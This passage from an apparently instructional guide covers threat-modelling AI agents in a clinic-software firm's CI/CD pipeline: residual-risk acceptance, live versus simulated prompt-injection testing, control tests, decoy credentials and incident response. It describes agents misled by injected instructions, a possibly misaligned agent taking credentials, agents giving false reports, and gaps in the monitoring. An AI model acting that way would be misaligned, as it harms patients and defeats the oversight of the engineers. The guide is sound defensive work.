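Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen controls are in place. Someone with the authority to stop the agent should accept it in writing. At Pellbrook this is the managing director, who answers to the clinics. The head of engineering prepares the statement but doesn't approve it, because approving it would mean judging their own department's work.

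Agent C could propose a Terraform change that deletes or exposes patients' appointments, and an engineer could approve it. To reduce this risk, the deployment role can't delete databases, a script checks each plan, an engineer approves the exact plan, and a nightly backup is kept in a separate account. The script and the engineer may still miss a dangerous change. Restoring a deleted database could lose up to a day of clinics' entries, and a backup can't help if a network change exposes health details. Pellbrook estimates that accidental deletions would cost $80,000 a year, with a range of $8,000 to $800,000. The estimate includes only one control, a gate that catches 80% of deletions, because Pellbrook doesn't know how often its controls would fail together. Pellbrook has no frequency estimate for a misaligned agent, but the worst such an agent could do is expose every patient's appointments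 after a mistaken approval. Helen Marsh, the managing director, has accepted the remaining risk from 1 December 2026 to 31 May 2027. Pellbrook will review it sooner if Agent C gets a new model or permission, a control fails a test, or Pellbrook wants to remove the engineer's approval.

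## Testing the controls and responding when one fails

Helen Marsh accepted Pellbrook's remaining risk assuming that its controls work, but nobody has yet tried to get past them. A useful test needs a pipeline that runs real jobs and that Pellbrook can delete afterwards, because a successful attack could otherwise leave behind an altered cache or a leaked token.

### Why a simulation isn't enough

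Many security benchmarks for agents use simulated tools, so when the agent asks to run a command, the test program returns an invented result. Isbarov and colleagues compared three of these benchmarks with live runs on GitHub, using 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the 69 attacks worked live.

| Benchmark | Working attacks it missed, of 14 | Failed attacks it counted as working, of 55 | Agreement with live runs |
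|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the higher agreement only because they predicted that every attack would fail, which was right for 55 of the 69 channels. AgentDojo's miss rate is also imprecise (95% interval 45% to 88%) because only 14 attacks worked.

The errors occur because the simulators leave out parts of the real environment. If a model follows an instruction to read a token that a real runner would have saved, the simulated command returns nothing and the benchmark records a failed attack. AgentDojo's false alarms occur because it doesn't enforce the real sandbox's rules, which hide some credentials from the agent's commands and block connections to outside servers.

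The researchers point out that these benchmarks weren't designed to imitate a CI/CD runner, and that a simulator with the runner's files and settings would do better. Simulation is also useful for preparing a test. GitInject can rebuild an agent's prompt locally and test a text in under five seconds, while a live run takes one or two minutes. Pellbrook can draft its test texts this way and then confirm the results in live runs.

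For the live runs, Pellbrook creates a temporary public repository with copies of its workflows, branch rules and token settings. It connects the repository to the test cloud account, a test package registry and a model key with a low spending limit. A second GitHub account with no access acts as the outsider, because an attack that works from the owner's account may never start from an outsider's fork. After each series, Pellbrook saves the results and deletes the repository.

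### How many clean runs a claim needs

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Pellbrook sets this chance to 5% and solves for p to find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failed attacks. Isbarov and colleagues use a slightly different method, the Wilson interval.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible success rate, by the formula | By the Wilson interval |
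|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 43% |
| 20 | 14% | 16% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Pellbrook therefore needs about 60 clean runs to claim that an attack succeeds no more than about 5% of the time. Each run takes one or two minutes, so the full set takes an hour or two. For more than about 30 runs, 3/n approximates the formula well.

A 5% success rate could still be too high, because an outsider who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. If one of the 60 runs succeeds, Pellbrook has shown that the attack works, and repeating the series until no run succeeds would hide that result.

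The limit applies only to the attacks Pellbrook tried. Sixty runs of one blunt request for a token don't cover a request disguised as routine setup work, like the one that fooled Cline's triage agent. It is better to spread the runs over several wordings of each attack and report the results for each attack separately.

Most controls should hold whatever the model decides, so Pellbrook can test them by replacing the agent with a short script that attempts the forbidden action. If the cloud provider blocks the script's request to delete a database, it will block the same request from an agent with the same role. One run is usually enough, rather than 60, as long as the settings stay the same.

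### One test for each control

Before relying on a passing test, Pellbrook runs it once with the control switched off in the temporary pipeline. If the forbidden action still fails, the test is broken. Pellbrook judges results from GitHub's or the cloud provider's records, because an agent under an attacker's influence could give a false report.

| Control | Safe test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
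|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cache in the nightly release | From the triage job, save a harmless marker file under the cache name the release used to restore, then run the release | The package has no marker | The marker is in the build folder or package |
| No shell or web tool for Agent A or the commenting job | List the tools the harness offers when a run starts | Only tools for reading, labelling and commenting | A tool that runs commands or fetches web pages |
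| Instruction files from the main branch only | As an outsider, propose an AGENTS.md that asks for a certain harmless word in the review | The log shows only the main branch's file | The log lists the proposed file |
| No saved token in the fetched folder | Search the folder and print only "found" or "not found" | "Not found" | "Found" |
| Pinned actions and locked libraries | Move the tag of a test action and alter a library in the test registry | The old action runs, and the job rejects the library | The new action runs, or the library installs |
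| No cloud role in the test job | Have a script on an agent's branch request the role | Refusal | The script receives a credential |
| Conditions on the deployment role | Request the role from an unrelated repository and from an unreviewed branch | Two refusals | Either request succeeds |
| No permission to delete databases | Try to delete an empty test database with the deployment role | A permission error | The database disappears |
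| Plan check | Propose a change that would replace an empty test database | The script rejects the plan | The plan reaches an engineer |
| Approval of the exact plan | Swap the saved plan after approval | The deployment stops | The job applies the new plan |
| Review by named owners | Have someone outside the pipeline team approve a workflow edit | GitHub blocks the merge | GitHub allows the merge |
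| Capacity and restart limits | Request two booking servers, then have four copies of Agent C request restarts at once | The service refuses the first request and restarts one server at a time, up to the shared hourly limit | Capacity falls below four, or the copies exceed the limit |
| Spending cap | Send short requests with a test key capped at one dollar | The vendor refuses further requests | The bill passes the cap |
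| Outbound allowlist | From the release job, contact a web address and look up a DNS name, both owned by Pellbrook | Neither request arrives | Either request arrives |
| Logs held outside GitHub | Run a job, then delete the run and its log | The outside copy remains | No copy exists |
| Alerts | Use a decoy credential | The engineer on duty gets an alert that names its location | No alert arrives, or nobody reads it |
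| Separate backup | Restore last night's backup to a new database, then try to delete the backup with the deployment role | The appointments are there, and the deletion fails | Appointments are missing, or the backup disappears |

The test of instruction files has to rely on the log, because the word can be missing from the review even if the harness loaded the stranger's file. The model may have refused the request.

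Testing a copy can't show that the live settings match it, so Pellbrook repeats a few harmless tests on the live system, including the request for the deployment role from an unrelated repository. Datadog, a monitoring company, warns that if an AWS role lacks a proper condition, a workflow in any repository, even one outside the organisation, can obtain it. If the live request succeeds, the tester should stop without using the credential.

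#### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so any attempt to use it should trigger an alert. *Canary tokens* (2025), from the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, describes how decoy AWS keys exposed an attack on the company. In April 2025 an attacker stole secrets through a vulnerable GitHub workflow and ran a scanner to see which ones worked. The scanner tried a decoy key, which alerted the security team, and the key's location showed them where the attacker had got in.

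Pellbrook puts a different decoy in each job that runs an agent and another on a booking server, where a misaligned Agent C might pick it up. The decoys should have ordinary-looking names and stay out of the public repository's files, where automated scanners would find them and cause false alarms. Grafana Labs notes that the scanner in its case can recognise some free decoys without using them, so Pellbrook should also test its decoys with a common scanner.

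A decoy can't detect a thief who uses only real credentials. Grafana Labs learned of another breach, in May 2026, from a ransom demand. An alert for real credentials used in unusual places can cover part of this gap. Elastic's rule *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* looks for an AWS key used both in a GitHub workflow and from an unrelated network. Pellbrook can test it by using one of the test account's temporary keys on an office laptop. The rule treats Microsoft's and Amazon's networks as normal for CI/CD, so a thief who rents a server there might not trigger it.

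### What to do when a control fails

At two in the morning, someone uses the decoy from Agent A's job. GitHub advises treating a warning as real if the team can't quickly rule it out. The engineer on duty already has authority to stop the agents and follows this order:

1. Stop the triggers. Cancel running jobs, switch off GitHub Actions for the repository and stop every copy of every agent.
2. Preserve the logs held outside GitHub, and copy suspicious branches and files before deleting them.
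3. Revoke every credential that the affected jobs could reach.
4. Try the old credentials to prove that they no longer work.
5. Look for cloud and repository access that would outlive them.
6. Clear the build caches.
7. Compare published releases with their source.
8. Issue new credentials and restart the jobs one at a time.

If someone is using a stolen credential, the engineer revokes it first. The engineer issues new credentials last because the attacker might otherwise steal those too, as may have happened at Aqua when one old token still worked. While Agent C is off, engineers restart booking servers by hand.

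**Logs.** Pellbrook has to set up log copying to a system outside GitHub before an incident. Help Net Security reports that in the wfx-loot campaign, the only trace left on GitHub was often a skipped number in the list of workflow runs. Even an intact run log contains only what the steps printed, and GitHub notes that it omits network calls, file changes and background processes that print nothing, so Pellbrook also keeps the outbound filter's records. On GitHub's enterprise cloud plan, records of events such as cloning a repository last only seven days unless the customer streams them elsewhere. Pellbrook's cheaper plan has no streaming, so a small outside service copies each run's log as soon as the run ends.

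**Revocation.** Grafana Labs was breached in May 2026 through a credential it had failed to replace. On 11 May, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript libraries, and the code ran on Grafana Labs' runners. The company replaced many tokens that day and believed it had replaced them all, but it missed one because it had wrongly judged a workflow to be unaffected (Grafana Labs, 2026). According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), an attacker used that token on 14 May and began copying repositories that afternoon. The company confirmed the breach on 16 May, and didn't finish replacing or suspending the credentials the attacker might have reached until late on 17 May. It found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems and refused to pay the ransom.

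Pellbrook should therefore build its revocation list from the map and include every credential that an affected job could reach, even if the job's log looks clean. Trying each old credential after revocation would catch an error like Cline's, where staff deleted the wrong token. This test requires the old value, which GitHub doesn't display again once it is stored, so Pellbrook keeps sealed copies of its long-lived credentials in a separate vault. GitHub also recommends learning, before an incident, how to revoke each type of credential.

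To find lasting access like the access wfx-loot created, Pellbrook lists every key, role and trusted sign-in in the cloud account and compares the list with its approved Terraform files. A Terraform plan isn't enough, because it doesn't show resources created outside Terraform. On GitHub, the engineer checks for new webhooks, runners, apps and deploy keys, and for changes to workflow and instruction files.

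**Caches and releases.** Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. According to InfoQ (2026), they poisoned the build cache and took temporary publishing tokens from the release pipeline, so they didn't need a stolen npm password or key. The publishing workflow itself was unmodified, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. A team that replaced its secrets and checked the workflow file could still restore the attackers' code from the cache during the next release.

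The compromised releases also came from the expected publisher. Borecraft (2026), a personal website, reports that they carried valid provenance attestations. Pellbrook therefore rebuilds each recent release from its tagged commit, with an empty cache and locked library versions, and compares the files with the published package. Some differences, such as timestamps, are harmless, but somebody has to explain each one.

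Cline did a similar comparison after Clinejection and said, in messages published by adnanthekhan, that all 41 npm versions matched its source. The unauthorised release appeared six days later. A comparison covers only releases that already exist, so Pellbrook repeats the comparison after every release until it has completed the other steps.

If the attacker may have read patients' appointments, Pellbrook also has to find out whether the law requires it to notify the clinics, the patients or a regulator. The managing director reviews her decision to accept the risk before Agent A starts again.

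### When to update the threat model

A change can invalidate one part of the threat model and leave the rest intact.

| Change | Example at Pellbrook | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The commenting job gets a web search tool | Willison's three conditions, effective authority and the list of tools |
| New permission | Agent B may edit workflow files | Effective authority, threat statements and the worst-case exercise |
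| New trigger | Each new issue starts Agent A, instead of an hourly schedule | Who can start the job, and its access to the cache |
| New model version | The vendor replaces the reviewing agent's model | Every series of about 60 runs that depends on the model's judgement |
| New or edited instruction file | AGENTS.md tells agents to run another script | The files and jobs that the new instruction leads to, and the tests of agents that load it |

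A spelling correction in AGENTS.md needs only the usual review. Pellbrook's pipeline team decides whether an edit changes what an agent reads, runs or may write, and records the decision in the pull request.

Some changes happen without anyone at Pellbrook editing anything. While Isbarov and colleagues were doing their study, vendors added new kinds of file that agents load as instructions. GitHub's cache change in June also altered the map of every company that used its caches. Pellbrook specifies exact versions of the model and harness where vendors allow it, so that it can test an update before accepting it. It also reads GitHub's announcements once a month and repeats all its control tests every six months, before the managing director renews her acceptance.

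### A checklist for an outside reviewer

A person who didn't help to build the threat model should be able to judge whether it is complete. The reviewer gets read access to the documents, workflow files and test results, and answers yes or no to each item:

- Every agent and workflow job is on the diagram, with its trigger, machine, inputs and credentials. The reviewer picks three workflow files at random and finds their jobs there.
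- Every asset has an entry for loss of secrecy, integrity and availability.
- Every agent has a dated record of its effective authority, calculated with and without human approval.
- Each of the six threat sources has a threat statement for every agent, or a written reason why none applies.
- Each statement names a source, starting access, path, asset and consequence.
- Each path has at least one control that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, or a named person has accepted the risk in writing.
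- Each control has a dated test with an expected result, an actual result and a run with the control switched off.
- Each claim about a model's behaviour gives the model version, the attacks tried, the number of runs and the number of successes.
- In the past six months, a decoy alert has reached the engineer on duty, and Pellbrook has restored a backup and practised the response, including trying a revoked credential.
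- The statement of residual risk has an owner and an expiry date that hasn't passed.
- A named person is responsible for each change that requires an update.

The threat model is incomplete if the reviewer answers "no" to any item. The reviewer also spends an hour looking for a path that nobody has noticed, because even eleven "yes" answers can't rule one out. Pellbrook's first reviewer answers "no" to the item on control tests. The developers had tested whether the commenting job had a shell but hadn't listed its other tools, and the reviewer finds that its web tool is on by default.
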